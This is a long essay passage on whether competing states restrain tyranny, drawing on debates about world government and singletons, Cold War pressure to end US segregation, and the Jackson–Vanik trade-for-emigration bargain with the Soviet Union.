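Immanuel Kant, writing in 1795, feared that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and end in "the graveyard of freedom". He also expected it to collapse eventually into anarchy, because laws lose force as a government extends its range. That was a reasonable hope in the eighteenth century, when a ruler in one capital had to rely on distant governors and slow couriers. A government that ran its provinces through machines could be as strong at the edge of its territory as at the centre, and the collapse Kant foresaw might never come. Kant's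 ultimate ideal was still a world republic of free and equal citizens, but he proposed a federation of free states because he thought the republic was out of reach for the present.

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gave the modern debate a broader term, "singleton", for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democracy, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. A hegemon differs in that it may leave weaker countries independent. This matters for Caplan's argument because even a weak country can set an example. A hegemon might have to explain to its own officials why people in some small republic live better, though it might also decide to eliminate that republic.

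Bostrom noted that a bad singleton would not face the usual outside pressures, such as invasion, emigration and the example of more successful countries. He still thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, and he saw advantages in a good one, which could end arms races and stop any one state from using a technological lead to harm everyone else.

In a note to his chapter, Caplan reports Bostrom's suggestion that a world government might begin with one country using a breakthrough in artificial intelligence to subjugate the others. Caplan replies that modern communications would spread the breakthrough too quickly for that, so any world government will begin democratically, though it may decay later. If he is wrong about the speed, the world could go straight to dictatorship, with no democratic stage in which to build safeguards.

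Ilya Somin, a law professor, thinks despotism is the gravest danger of a world government, but much of his case is about people's ability to leave. In an essay for the Cato Institute, he argues that people choose better when they "vote with their feet" than when they vote in elections, because one ballot almost never changes the result, while a decision to move changes the mover's own life. If a world government became oppressive, there would be nowhere else to go. Somin admits that a world government might remove the barriers that now stop people from moving, but he doubts that it would.

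Caplan also argues that governments treat people better when they have to compete for investment and productive workers. Self-sufficiency undermines this part of his case even in a world with two hundred states, since no government would compete for workers it did not need.

Somin also warns that small risks add up. He imagines a democratic world government with a 1% chance each year of becoming a dictatorship, and says this makes a 37% chance over a century. But 37% is roughly the chance that it stays democratic for all hundred years (0.99^100), so the chance that it becomes a dictatorship is about 63%.

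But the calculation assumes that the risk stays the same and that dictatorship is permanent. *Singleton*, a LessWrong essay on the risks and benefits of world government, questions both assumptions. It suggests, from an admittedly informal reading of history, that severe turns for the worse become unlikely after the first few generations of leaders and that dictatorships are not very stable. If a fallen democracy had a 2% chance each year of recovering, a world government with Somin's 1% risk would spend about a third of its time as a dictatorship over the long run. That is still a large share, and surveillance and machine police could push the chance of recovery towards zero.

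*Singleton* proposes isolated societies, especially Tokugawa Japan, as a rough test. From the 1630s its rulers forbade Japanese people to leave on pain of death and allowed only tightly controlled foreign trade. They tortured and killed Christians, who had nowhere to flee. But the country was peaceful for most of the next two centuries, and there is little sign that isolation made its government steadily crueller. The arrival of American warships in 1853 showed how far Japan had fallen behind, and its government was gone within fifteen years, much as Caplan would expect.

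Foreign opinion helped persuade Japan to abolish judicial torture in the 1870s. Western governments cited its harsh laws as a reason to keep their own citizens out of Japanese courts, and Japan's new rulers wanted equal treatment from these stronger countries. A self-sufficient hegemon would not have this motive for reform, because no other country would be stronger.

### Could a world state restrain itself?

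Defenders of world government reply that it could be federal, with power divided inside it. Bostrom says that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within its borders, which would preserve some of the benefits of having other societies to learn from and move to. Herb Kahler, a reader commenting on Caplan's first summary of his argument at Econlib (2005), argued that a would-be world dictator would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse for emergency powers. Orwell's novel supports this point, because its three governments rely on war fever to keep the Party loyal.

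Somin answers that federal limits tend to give way in a crisis, citing the growth of central power in the United States, Canada and Australia. Those countries remained free, so his examples only weakly support his argument. Automation creates a harder problem for the federal plan. If the central government commands all the machines, a province can protest but cannot resist. If the provinces have machines strong enough to defy the centre, the world has a balance of power again, and the centre no longer meets Bostrom's definition. A federation can still restrain its rulers through courts, elections and free movement, but only if the people who control the machines obey the courts.

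The other reply is that a world state could end cruelty everywhere, which no collection of rival states has ever done. Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, complains that people who worry about global catastrophe dwell on the risks of government and forget the risks of anarchy. Caplan's own figures support Hughes: about 65 million civilian deaths attributed to Maoist China, 25 million to Nazi Germany and 20 million to the Soviet Union. Some historians consider the communist totals too high, but even much lower ones would be appalling, and all these deaths happened in a world of many independent and often hostile states.

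So freer neighbours may have shortened the worst tyrannies, but they did not prevent them. People who care most about the next famine or massacre have reason to want a strong and decent authority above the states, while those who care most about the very long run have reason to fear it, since an authority able to stop every torturer could also torture anyone. 80,000 Hours leans towards somewhat more global cooperation but says it is unsure how to weigh the two dangers. That seems about right, though cooperation that states can leave is much safer than a permanent union.

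### Where Orwell and Caplan part

Orwell and Caplan disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Caplan accepts that Orwell's world would be stable. If every country were totalitarian, officials who travelled would see nothing to envy. The main threat to such a world would be secession, since each new country might liberalise and make the rest look bad. Caplan values rival states because some of them are better places to live, and Gibbon's fugitive also needed a better place to go.

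Orwell came close to this view. According to *Toward European Unity*, an encyclopedia article on his 1947 essay of that name, he judged a world divided between a few totalitarian powers to be both the most likely outcome and the worst, and feared that it could last for thousands of years. His remedy was a rival of a different character, a democratic socialist federation in western Europe that was independent of both Washington and Moscow. Three self-sufficient powers would do a persecuted person little good unless at least one of them was not totalitarian, and self-sufficiency doesn't guarantee that.

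A better neighbour helps only if people can learn about it or reach it. In Orwell's novel, ordinary citizens never meet foreigners and may not learn their languages, because contact would show them that most of what they hear about other countries is false. Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Part 6*, Caplan's 2021 post on the chapter, calls the regime's fear of contact paranoid. This is compatible with his earlier claim that foreign contact ruined the Soviet elite, because contact endangers a tyrant when the other side lives better. In Orwell's world the foreigners are equally miserable, so an official who met them would learn only that they were human too.

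Caplan also finds it hard to believe that rulers fanatical enough to start a nuclear war would stop just short of ruin. But he accepts Orwell's point about safety from conquest, and gives the example of North Korea, whose weapons let its rulers ignore world opinion.

The last difference is over technology, and AI fits neither account well. Orwell's states stay evenly matched because science has almost stopped, while Caplan's hermit state is in danger because science continues elsewhere. Rapid progress in AI would make Orwell's deadlock hard to sustain, since one state could pull ahead and conquer the others, and rulers would again have good reason to fear defeat. That fear gave rulers some reason to spare people when armies and laboratories needed them, but the rulers of an automated state would build more machines instead. If the state lost anyway, its prisoners' treatment would depend on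 the winner, and if it won, they would live under the world government that Caplan feared.

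## Cold War rivalry and racial segregation in the United States

In the earlier cases, rivals sometimes sheltered a ruler's victims or beat him in war, but they seldom made him kinder. The early Cold War is the best-documented case in which a rival may have led a government to treat its own people better. In the 1940s the southern states of the United States forced Black people into separate schools, kept most of them from voting and rarely punished the white mobs that murdered them. The federal government had tolerated this for two generations. Between 1948 and 1957 it ordered the armed forces to desegregate, asked the Supreme Court to end school segregation, and sent soldiers to escort Black students to class. The legal historian Mary Dudziak argued in *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative* (1988) that competition with the Soviet Union was one of the critical reasons for this change.

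In her account, the Soviet Union publicised American racism because the two powers were rivals, and the news reached countries whose friendship both wanted. American officials concluded that it was reducing American influence, and they pressed for change at home. The documents leave little doubt that officials worried, but it is harder to establish how much their worry helped Black southerners.

### The foreign audience

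In July 1946 a white mob in Monroe, Georgia, killed four Black people. By late August the Soviet newspaper *Trud* had run an editorial about the killings, the poll taxes that kept Black people from voting, and the debt laws that tied Black farmers to the land. By 1949 the American embassy in Moscow ranked the treatment of Black Americans among the main themes of Soviet propaganda about the United States. An official there wrote, probably correctly, that this had nothing to do with any wish to help Black Americans, but a rival can embarrass a government without caring about its victims.

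Newspapers in other countries criticized American segregation without Soviet prompting. One Indian newspaper ran the headline "Untouchability Banished in India: Worshipped in America". In November 1947 a hotel in Biloxi, Mississippi, refused to let Haiti's minister of agriculture stay or eat with the other delegates to a conference. He went home, and Haiti's ambassador warned that his government might decline such invitations in future. In 1950 a Dutch diplomat told the American embassy that America's opponents had one extremely effective theme in Europe, America's treatment of Black people, and that it worked even better in Asia.

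Foreign protest achieved little when it was aimed at officials who did not need foreign goodwill. In 1946 a Mississippi court sentenced two Black fourteen-year-olds, James Lewis and Charles Trudell, to death for murdering their white employer. The American embassy in London received 302 protests, and three members of Parliament telegraphed President Truman. The British government declined to intervene, the governor refused clemency, and Mississippi executed both boys. In Virginia, foreign and communist protest may even have hurt seven Black men facing execution for rape. The governor refused to spare any of them, partly because he did not want to seem swayed by radicals.

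The loss that foreigners could impose (L in the condition set out earlier) fell on the presidents and diplomats who handled foreign relations, while the gain from segregation (G) went mostly to southern politicians and their white voters. Truman risked southern votes by supporting civil rights, and in 1948 southern Democrats ran their own candidate against him. But he did not need segregation to stay in office the way a dictator needs his secret police. That makes this an easier case for outside pressure than most.

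### From embarrassment to the Supreme Court

Dean Acheson, then acting Secretary of State, wrote in 1946 that discrimination was damaging relations with other countries. Truman's committee on civil rights quoted him the following year and gave moral, economic and international reasons for reform. Southerners in Congress could block any civil rights bill, but Truman could still give orders to the army, and his Justice Department could submit arguments to the Supreme Court in other people's lawsuits. From 1948 it did so in cases about house sales, railway dining cars and universities. Its dining-car brief quoted Soviet magazines and the Soviet and Polish delegates to the United Nations.

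The most important of these briefs came in December 1952, in *Brown v. Board of Education*, a group of cases brought by Black families against segregated schools. The brief devoted nearly two pages to a new letter from Acheson, by then Secretary of State. He wrote that the damage abroad had grown steadily for six years, that foreign critics at the United Nations had singled out segregated schools, and that discrimination was a "source of constant embarrassment" in daily diplomacy. In May 1954 the Court ruled unanimously that segregated public schools violated the Constitution. Within an hour the government's radio station, Voice of America, was broadcasting the news to Eastern Europe. The American consul in Dakar reported that school segregation had done more than anything else to lower American prestige among Africans there, and that the ruling would almost certainly help.

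Perhaps officials who wanted reform for moral reasons cited foreign opinion because that argument was most likely to win. Dudziak replies that the State Department's files are full of anxious reports about how segregation looked abroad, many of which the public was never meant to see. The reports are convincing evidence of what diplomats believed, but weaker evidence of what the government's lawyers believed, since their job was to persuade. The files also contain many hostile editorials but little sign that any country changed sides over segregation, although expecting such a loss can be enough to restrain a government.

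It is harder to show that the argument moved the judges. Their opinion does not mention the Cold War, and Dudziak did not claim in 1988 that it decided their votes. *Brown as a Cold War Case* (Dudziak, 2004) adds evidence from the judges' travels and speeches. When Justice William O. Douglas visited India in 1950, the first question he got was why America tolerated lynching, and he wrote that the treatment of minorities strongly affected relations with India. Chief Justice Earl Warren said that the American system was on trial abroad, but he said it in August 1954, three months after the ruling.

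The legal scholar Derrick Bell had argued since 1980 that Black Americans gain rights only when white interests coincide with theirs. His chapter *Brown as an Anticommunist Decision* presents Cold War concerns as the motivation for the *Brown* ruling, although he also thought civil rights progress would have come without the ruling. The evidence supports the weaker claim that the judges knew segregation hurt the United States in the Cold War and that this gave them one more reason to rule as they did.

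### Little Rock and the limits of embarrassment

In September 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep nine Black students out of Central High School in Little Rock. Newspapers around the world followed the story. President Eisenhower had repeatedly refused to endorse the *Brown* ruling in public, but he sent in federal troops. He told the country on television that its enemies were gloating, and the foreign press praised him.

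Arkansas then adopted a "pupil placement" law, which let school officials decide case by case whether a child could change schools. Officials could use such laws to keep most schools segregated without mentioning race. The Supreme Court upheld laws of this kind, and foreign newspapers that had covered Little Rock in detail did not report the decisions. Dudziak (1997) concluded in *The Little Rock Crisis and Foreign Affairs* that an image of constitutional equality was enough to satisfy the foreign-policy motive. In the terms of the condition, southern officials had reduced p, the chance that outsiders would see what was happening and act, by using administrative decisions instead of soldiers to keep schools segregated.

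*How Brown Changed Race Relations* (Klarman, 1994) shows how little the ruling achieved at first. Across the South, about 0.16% of Black children went to school with white children in 1959–60, and 1.2% did in 1963–64. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 then put segregated districts at risk of losing federal money, and Congress greatly increased the amount at stake. The share of Black children in school with white children reached 32% in 1968–69 and 91% in 1972–73. Southern officials gave way when Washington could withhold money they needed. By 1967–68, federal funds made up between 17% and 20% of public school budgets in Mississippi, Alabama and South Carolina.

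### Black voters, soldiers and marchers

Klarman counts the Cold War as one cause among many, along with the migration of Black people to northern cities where they could vote, the decline of southern farming, rising literacy, a growing Black middle class and the democratic ideals of the Second World War. Several of these were having an effect before the Cold War began. Membership of the NAACP, the main civil rights organisation, rose from 50,000 in 1940 to 450,000 in 1946. The number of registered Black voters in the former Confederate states rose from 151,000 in 1940 to 900,000 in 1950.

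Truman had domestic reasons for acting when he did. In November 1947 his adviser Clark Clifford warned that Black voters might go to his opponents in the next election and urged him to go as far as he could on minority rights. In 1948 the union leader A. Philip Randolph called for civil disobedience against the segregated army, and that summer Truman ordered its desegregation. Most units stayed segregated until the Korean War, when white units ran short of men while Black units had too many. Fighting an enemy army helped end the army's segregation because the government needed Black soldiers, and machine soldiers would remove that kind of need.

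Klarman thinks the *Brown* ruling helped mainly by provoking its opponents. It drove white moderates out of southern politics and brought in men who would use violence to defend segregation. In 1963, police in Birmingham, Alabama, turned dogs and fire hoses on peaceful demonstrators, many of them children. White northerners saw it on television and demanded laws to stop it. The resulting laws raised the share of eligible Black people registered to vote in Mississippi from 6.7% in 1964 to 59.4% in 1968.

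On this account, the viewers who mattered most were American voters, not foreigners. But the Wilson Quarterly's *From Jim Crow to Civil Rights*, a review of Klarman's later book of the same name, reports that he also considered pressures from outside the South, including the rivalry with Moscow, essential to ending segregation. The timing is consistent with foreign and domestic opinion mattering at different stages. Foreign opinion best explains why the federal government sided with Black families in court from 1948, when few northern white voters were pressing it to. The movement and the voters it won over explain why Congress finally enforced the principle.

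People abroad also depended on the civil rights movement for information. In 1947 the NAACP sent the United Nations a petition, written mainly by the scholar W. E. B. Du Bois, about the treatment of Black Americans. Eleanor Roosevelt, who belonged to both the NAACP's board and the American delegation, refused to introduce it because she feared it would damage the country's reputation. The Soviet Union proposed an investigation, but the Commission on Human Rights rejected the idea, and the United Nations did nothing. Walter White, who led the NAACP, recalled that the Soviet, British and South African governments were pleased to have the petition but feared that the United Nations might examine them next. Governments may therefore share an interest in avoiding investigation even when they welcome each other's embarrassment.

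### Rivalry as a reason to repress

The same rivalry gave Washington a reason to silence people. In March 1947 Truman ordered loyalty investigations of federal employees. In 1951 he lowered the standard for dismissal to "reasonable doubt" about an employee's loyalty, and officials reopened 565 cases they had already cleared. That year William Patterson, a lawyer who led the communist-linked Civil Rights Congress, gave the United Nations a petition that accused the United States of genocide and listed 153 killings of Black people since 1945. The State Department took away his passport. It also sent Black speakers abroad to describe American progress, which was much easier than desegregating southern schools.

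This repression probably slowed the movement. The *New York Times* reported more civil rights demonstrations per year, on average, in 1946–48 than in 1957–59, and Klarman considers fear of the communist label a plausible explanation. The NAACP resolved to expel communists from its branches. Dudziak holds that the Cold War harmed the movement and destroyed lives but also gave the movement's more cautious members a powerful argument.

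White supremacists also used the Cold War to defend segregation. *Brown and Red* (Briker and Driver, 2022) shows that many of them argued, often sincerely, that the fight against communism required it. They claimed that a strong central government was a step towards communism and that integration would divide the country in the face of its enemy. Before *Brown*, at least one federal court cited anticommunism when it rejected a challenge to segregation. Herman Talmadge, a governor of Georgia, dismissed the diplomats' argument in a book that sold widely: "Who cares what the Reds say! Who cares what Pravda prints!" The rivalry gave Americans a common enemy, but they still disagreed about whether segregation helped or hurt the fight against it.

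Some of the rivalry's worst effects were in other countries. In 1965 and 1966 the Indonesian army and its allies killed some 500,000 people or more, most of them real or supposed communists. The United States encouraged the army, and a US embassy official gave it lists of Communist Party members. The United States also supported Guatemalan governments that massacred Maya villagers, and it protected South Africa from heavier sanctions for decades. The Soviet Union armed cruel governments too. A great power that wanted to look better than its rival at home could still support foreign rulers who tortured people, because they were loyal to it.

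The rivalry did little to soften Soviet rule, although Moscow was courting the same newly independent countries. In November 1956 Soviet troops crushed a revolt in Hungary, where about 2,500 Hungarians died and some 200,000 fled. India, the largest of the newly independent states, voted against a United Nations resolution that called for free elections there. American officials had expected this problem. A 1952 report on their propaganda, which Dudziak quotes, found that people in South and South-East Asia cared far more about colonialism and race than about communism. Their opinion therefore restrained Washington on segregation more than Moscow on police terror.

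Soviet citizens were also much less able to use foreign opinion. In 1969 a group of dissidents appealed to the United Nations, as the NAACP had done, and over the next few years the authorities imprisoned or exiled most of its members or confined them in psychiatric hospitals. Direct bargaining over emigration later won some concessions from Moscow, but competition for prestige achieved little by itself.

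### Whether external threats increase repression

Most statistical studies find that governments at war treat their own people worse. In *Repression of Human Rights to Personal Integrity in the 1980s* (1994), Steven Poe and Neal Tate studied 153 countries from 1980 to 1987. They measured political imprisonment, torture, disappearances and killings on a five-level scale, using the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. International war made repression worse even after they allowed for democracy, wealth, population and the previous year's repression. Civil war had a larger effect. A later study by Poe, Tate and Linda Camp Keith, covering 1976 to 1993, found the same pattern.

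The estimated effect of international war was only a fraction of one level in the first year. It grows in a long war because one year's repression carries over into the next. For illustration, suppose war adds 0.2 of a level each year and 70% of the increase carries over from each year to the next. The total then approaches 0.2 / (1 − 0.7), or about two-thirds of a level. That could be the difference between occasional and widespread torture in a country already close to that threshold, but it would not turn a country like Sweden into a police state.

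Christian Davenport's 2007 review, *State Repression and Political Order*, found that governments almost always answer challenges to their authority with some form of repression. His study of 137 countries from 1976 to 1996 found that democracy restrains this tendency, though less reliably during conflict. The aim of a conflict also seems to matter, as Thorin Wright's *Territorial Revision and State Repression* (2014) linked repression especially to states that try to change their borders by force. Using surveys from 33 countries, Marc Hutchison and Douglas Gibler (2007) found that people whose territory is under threat are less willing to grant political rights to groups they dislike, which may help explain why even democracies become harsher.

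*Domestic Political Consequences of International Rivalry* (2020), by Daehee Bak, Kerry Chávez and Toby Rider, links having an international rival to more repression at home, even when the rivals are not fighting. All these results warrant caution. Daniel Hill and Zachary Jones (2014) found that few of the usual explanations for repression helped much to predict it in data held back from the original calculation. A brutal government may also start more conflicts, in which case its brutality partly explains the war.

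None of these studies measures competition for foreign goodwill, so they do not refute Dudziak, but they suggest that her case is unusual. A government whose rival might invade has reason to fear disloyalty at home. If the rival also competes with it for friends abroad, it has reason to look decent too. The United States faced both pressures from the Soviet Union, which may be why the same administration argued against segregation and investigated its own employees for disloyalty.

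### Would a self-sufficient state care?

In May 1948, after police in Alabama arrested an American senator for trying to use the "colored" entrance to a church, the Shanghai newspaper *Ta Kung Pao* wrote that the atomic bomb and the dollar would be enough if the United States wanted only to dominate the world, but that to lead the world it would also need "a kind of moral superiority". This distinction between dominating and leading fits automated states well.

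In the 1950s, the United States had practical reasons to want to lead other countries. It needed foreign airfields, uranium, allied soldiers and votes at the United Nations. A self-sufficient state would have little use for the uranium or the soldiers. If it still had rivals, it might want radar sites or bases in third countries, but it could often get these by paying or threatening their rulers, who might not care how it treated a minority at home. A hegemon would have no rival to outbid. A ruler who still wanted foreign admiration for its own sake could settle for propaganda, such as a flattering film about his country's schools, instead of reform.

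The restraint also depended on citizens who could press the government for change. Black Americans could sue, petition, march and, in the North, vote, and reporters could photograph what the police did to them. They also had economic power. The Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56 hurt the bus company because most of its passengers were Black. Automation would remove much of that economic power and help a government prevent people from recording police violence.

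Courts, elections and a free press do not depend directly on anyone's labour, so a democracy that became self-sufficient could keep them. Its minorities might then still be able to shame it internationally, if enough of their fellow citizens cared. The rulers of a self-sufficient dictatorship would not have to answer to such citizens. If foreign criticism troubled them, they would usually find it easier to hide their prisoners than to free them.

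## Trade for emigration: the Jackson–Vanik amendment

Soviet Jews gained something from their government's wish for American trade, though its competition for foreign admirers did almost nothing for Soviet citizens. In the 1970s the US Congress offered the Soviet Union normal tariffs and cheap credit if it would let people leave. Rich governments had often offered such terms to poor countries that depended on them. But the Soviet Union was a nuclear superpower with most of the raw materials it needed, so its response is a better guide to how a nearly self-sufficient state might react.

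### The exit tax

On 3 August 1972 officials at Soviet visa offices posted price lists. Graduates who wanted to emigrate now had to pay the state 4,500 to 12,000 roubles, and more if they held a research degree. A young engineer or scientist earned 100 to 120 roubles a month, so the basic charge equalled three to ten years' pay. These figures are from the Wende Museum's *The Education Tax and the Jackson-Vanik Amendment*, a chapter by a Jewish activist who was a "refusenik", someone denied permission to emigrate.

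The timing was bad for Moscow, which needed Congress to approve a new trade agreement. The agreement, signed in October 1972, promised Soviet goods most-favoured-nation status, meaning the same tariffs as goods from most other countries. Senator Abraham Ribicoff told Time that he could not see how anyone could vote for it while the Russians were "trading in human lives". Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed to deny normal tariffs and government credit to any communist country that blocked emigration or charged heavily for it. When Jackson formally introduced his amendment in March 1973, more than three-quarters of the Senate supported it.

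The Politburo, the committee that ran the Soviet Union, met four days later, and a transcript survives. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained that the tax was wrecking his coming visit to Washington. He read out figures showing that of 28,816 Jews who left in 1972, 912 had paid a total of 4.4 million roubles, and that in the first two months of 1973, 393 people had paid about 1.6 million. "Why do we need this million?" he asked. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, apologised for being slow to carry out an earlier instruction and said that collection had now stopped. Brezhnev did not want to repeal the law or put the new orders in writing, and he worried that officials might blurt out that the change was tactical. Two days later, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Victor Louis Says USSR Will No Longer Implement Head Tax* (1973) reported the news, citing Louis, a Soviet journalist with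 Kremlin connections.

Historians rarely find the leaders of a dictatorship agreeing in private to ease a measure because of a foreign threat. Such an agreement is stronger evidence of outside influence than the American cables about segregation. But the concession was small, since most emigrants had never paid the tax and Brezhnev still wanted to keep academicians and even mid-level specialists in the country.

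### How the bargain fell apart

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, thought Congress should now stop. In April 1973 he told a group of Jewish leaders that the administration had already used the trade bill effectively to get rid of the tax, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, which draws on a tape of the meeting. He wanted to return to steady private pressure from the president, though by his own account private diplomacy had worked with the public threat of the trade bill behind it.

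Jackson wanted free emigration, and in the bargaining he proposed a figure of 60,000 people a year. In October 1974 he and Kissinger exchanged letters setting out what they understood Moscow would do. Eight days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, wrote to Kissinger that his government had given no assurances. JTA's *Gromyko Repudiates Letter of Understanding Between Kissinger and Jackson on Soviet Emigration* reported the letter when Moscow published it in December.

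By then Congress had also reduced what Moscow stood to gain. Senator Adlai Stevenson III had added a limit of $300 million on government credit to the Soviet Union over four years. Moscow had hoped for as much as $40 billion, according to *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*, an encyclopedia article. The limit was less than 1% of that. The Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin (1974), recorded in *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin* that he told Kissinger this was "next to nothing" between such large countries. Kissinger said he had not known about the limit and called President Ford. Ford signed the trade act on 3 January 1975, and eleven days later Kissinger announced that Moscow had rejected the deal.

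The Soviet Union would have faced Stevenson's limit however many Jews it released, so the limit took away most of the reward for releasing them. Normal tariffs were still on offer, but they mattered less because the country mainly sold raw materials, on which American tariffs were already low. Complying had also become politically harder, because the law required the president to certify that he had received assurances about free emigration, so Brezhnev would have had to give way in public. In 1987 the Christian Science Monitor's *Aid Soviet Jewish emigration* proposed judging Moscow by how many people it let go rather than by its assurances, which would have been easier for a proud government to accept.

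### Emigration, grain and arms talks

Counts of the emigrants differ slightly, so the figures below are rounded. The figures up to 1975 come from a paper in the Reagan Library.

| Year | Soviet Jews who left | Relations with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 14,300 | Arms talks under way |
| 1972 | 31,300 | Arms treaties; large grain purchase; exit tax |
| 1973 | 34,800 | Moscow stops collecting the tax; Middle East war |
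| 1974 | 20,200 | Bargaining over the amendment; credit limit |
| 1975 | 13,200 | Moscow rejects the trade deal; Helsinki accords; five-year grain agreement |
| 1976 | 14,300 | Arms talks stall |
| 1977 | 16,700 | Arms talks resume |
| 1978 | 28,900 | Arms talks advance |
| 1979 | 51,300 | Second arms treaty in June; invasion of Afghanistan in December |
| 1980 | 21,500 | US grain embargo; Senate shelves the arms treaty |
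| 1981 | 9,400 | US lifts the grain embargo |
| 1982 | 2,700 | New arms talks make little progress |
| 1983 | 1,300 | New grain agreement; Moscow walks out of arms talks |
| 1984 | 900 | No nuclear arms talks |
| 1985 | 1,100 | Arms talks resume; Gorbachev takes power |
| 1986 | 900 | Reykjavik summit |
| 1987 | 8,100 | Treaty on medium-range missiles |
| 1988 | 19,000 | Soviet troops begin to leave Afghanistan |
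| 1989 | 71,000 | Soviet troops finish leaving |
| 1990 | 213,000 | New trade agreement; first waiver of the amendment |

People who think the law worked point to the late 1970s and the late 1980s. *Jackson-Vanik Agreement* argues that emigration soared whenever Moscow wanted American trade, and Moscow could not get that trade on normal terms without satisfying Congress. Jackson thought loosening the law after January 1975 would reward a breach of good faith.

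Kissinger gave the opposite account in a speech in San Francisco. According to JTA's *Kissinger*, he charged that Congress had thrown away its economic leverage and sharply reduced emigration, while other industrial countries supplied the credit and technology. The early figures are consistent with his account. Emigration rose from about 1,000 in 1970 to more than 31,000 in 1972, before Jackson had introduced his amendment, and was far lower in the year after the law passed.

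But the law cannot explain the whole fall, because emigration had already dropped by 42% in 1974. The House of Representatives had passed the amendment in December 1973, which may have annoyed Moscow, but the war that October had also made Israel a more frightening place to move to. The later peaks are just as hard to credit to the law. In 1979 Brezhnev wanted the Senate to approve an arms treaty as well as better trade terms, and he got neither. By 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev was loosening controls on everyone, and many more Jews wanted to leave a country whose economy was failing.

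Grain deals match the emigration figures least well. The United States lifted its grain embargo in 1981 and signed a new grain agreement with the Soviet Union in 1983, yet emigration kept falling until only about a hundred Jews a month were leaving. Emigration followed the general state of relations much more closely than any one deal. An analysis in the Reagan Library has a similar conclusion about 1970 to 1980, with the caveat that nobody could be certain until the Soviet archives opened. The Politburo transcript released since then supports that conclusion.

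Overall, threatening to pass the amendment worked better than passing it. Brezhnev gave way in 1973, when he still expected a large reward and could pretend that nobody had forced him. The law that followed offered a small reward and required him to concede publicly.

### Helsinki and the yearly review of China

On 1 August 1975 the Soviet Union, the United States, Canada and nearly all the countries of Europe signed the Helsinki accords. Moscow got a promise that nobody would change Europe's borders by force, which in practice meant acceptance of the map it had drawn after 1945. In exchange it promised to respect human rights and accepted a "third basket" of commitments on reuniting families, travel and the spread of information. Western leaders did not demand much. According to Dobrynin's record of December 1974, Kissinger told him that the American and French presidents would finish the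 talks if Moscow made "at least a small gesture" towards them on the third basket.

Moscow received its main benefit from the Helsinki accords on the day it signed them, so the West had little left to withhold. Dissidents founded a group in Moscow in 1976 to report violations, and by 1982 the authorities had jailed or exiled so many of its members that the rest disbanded it. The political scientist Daniel Thomas argued in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the accords still helped bring down communism, because they gave dissidents a text their governments had signed and follow-up conferences where foreigners would raise their cases. That is plausible for Poland and Czechoslovakia over fifteen years, but the accords did little to help someone in a labour camp in 1978.

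China's trade status, unlike the recognition of borders, came up for renewal every year. China got normal tariffs in 1980 through a waiver of the Jackson–Vanik rules. After the army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, members of Congress used the yearly renewal to argue about human rights in general. In May 1993 President Clinton ordered that the next renewal would depend on "overall, significant progress" on human rights. China released a few well-known prisoners, but its police also detained dissidents around the time of the American Secretary of State's visit in March 1994. In May 1994 Clinton acknowledged that China had not made the progress he had asked for, but he renewed its status anyway and said future renewals would not depend on human rights.

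The threatened loss was much larger than in the Soviet case, since Americans were buying more than $30 billion of Chinese goods a year. But American importers and exporters also had a great deal to lose, and they lobbied hard. China's leaders evidently judged, correctly, that Clinton would not carry out the threat. In terms of the condition set out earlier, L was large but p was small.

### Whether trade spreads better or worse treatment

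Trade might also improve a country's conduct without government threats, if foreign customers demand better. Scholars call this the California effect, after the carmakers who adopted that state's strict standards to sell there. Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash reported in *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (2009) that a developing country's labour rights depend less on how much it trades than on the labour standards of the countries that buy from it.

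Cao, Greenhill and Prakash (2013), in *Where Is the Tipping Point?*, looked for the same pattern in human rights, using data on 136 countries from 1982 to 2004. They expected governments to change such entrenched practices only under heavy pressure, and found that a country's human rights record followed those of its customers only if the customers' average record was good enough. On this evidence, one customer with a good record among many with bad ones would have little effect.

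In *The Shanghai Effect*, Adolph, Quince and Prakash (2016) studied what happens when the new customer has low labour standards, using 49 African countries, most of which were selling more and more to China. For each country and year, they averaged the labour standards of the countries it exported to, weighted by how much each bought, and tested whether that average predicted the exporter's own labour practices a year later. They controlled for the exporter's wealth, population, democracy, foreign investment, civil war and previous labour score.

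A one-point fall in the customers' average was associated with a fall of 0.15 points in the exporter's own score the next year. Since 55% of each year's score carries over to the next, the effect of a lasting one-point fall builds up to 0.15 / (1 − 0.55), or about a third of a point. If a country moves a tenth of its exports from a customer that scores 24 to one that scores 12, the average falls by 1.2 points and the country's own score eventually falls by about 0.4.

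When Adolph and colleagues simulated the growth of exports to China, the effect on Africa as a whole was slight, and even the ten most affected countries rarely lost as much as a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect depended most on which buyers China replaced. Little changed if its purchases added to a country's exports, but nine countries lost half a point or more if they displaced sales to Europe and the United States. Mauritania and Zambia, which sent nearly half their exports to China, were among the worst affected.

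So trade can make treatment worse as well as better. A rich and cruel bloc that still bought ore abroad might make its suppliers slightly harsher without meaning to. The results are less useful for judging whether customers could get a great power to treat its people less harshly, because they concern unions and working conditions more than torture, and because the African exporters were small countries selling to much larger ones.

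### Who has to want the trade

Cutting off trade puts pressure on a great power only if it badly wants the goods and cannot get them elsewhere. Moscow badly wanted grain, but when President Carter restricted sales in January 1980 over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Argentina supplied much of what Moscow needed. American farmers were furious, and President Reagan lifted the embargo in April 1981, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan.

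The people who would lose from a cut in trade must also be willing to bear the loss, or the cut's supporters must be strong enough to overrule them. This condition was easy to meet in 1974, because few Americans did much business with the Soviet Union and the amendment left cash sales of grain alone. But Moscow could do without what Congress withheld. In 1994 Clinton could have withheld something that China wanted very much, but American companies would have lost too much. Today's controls on chips and minerals face the same two difficulties.

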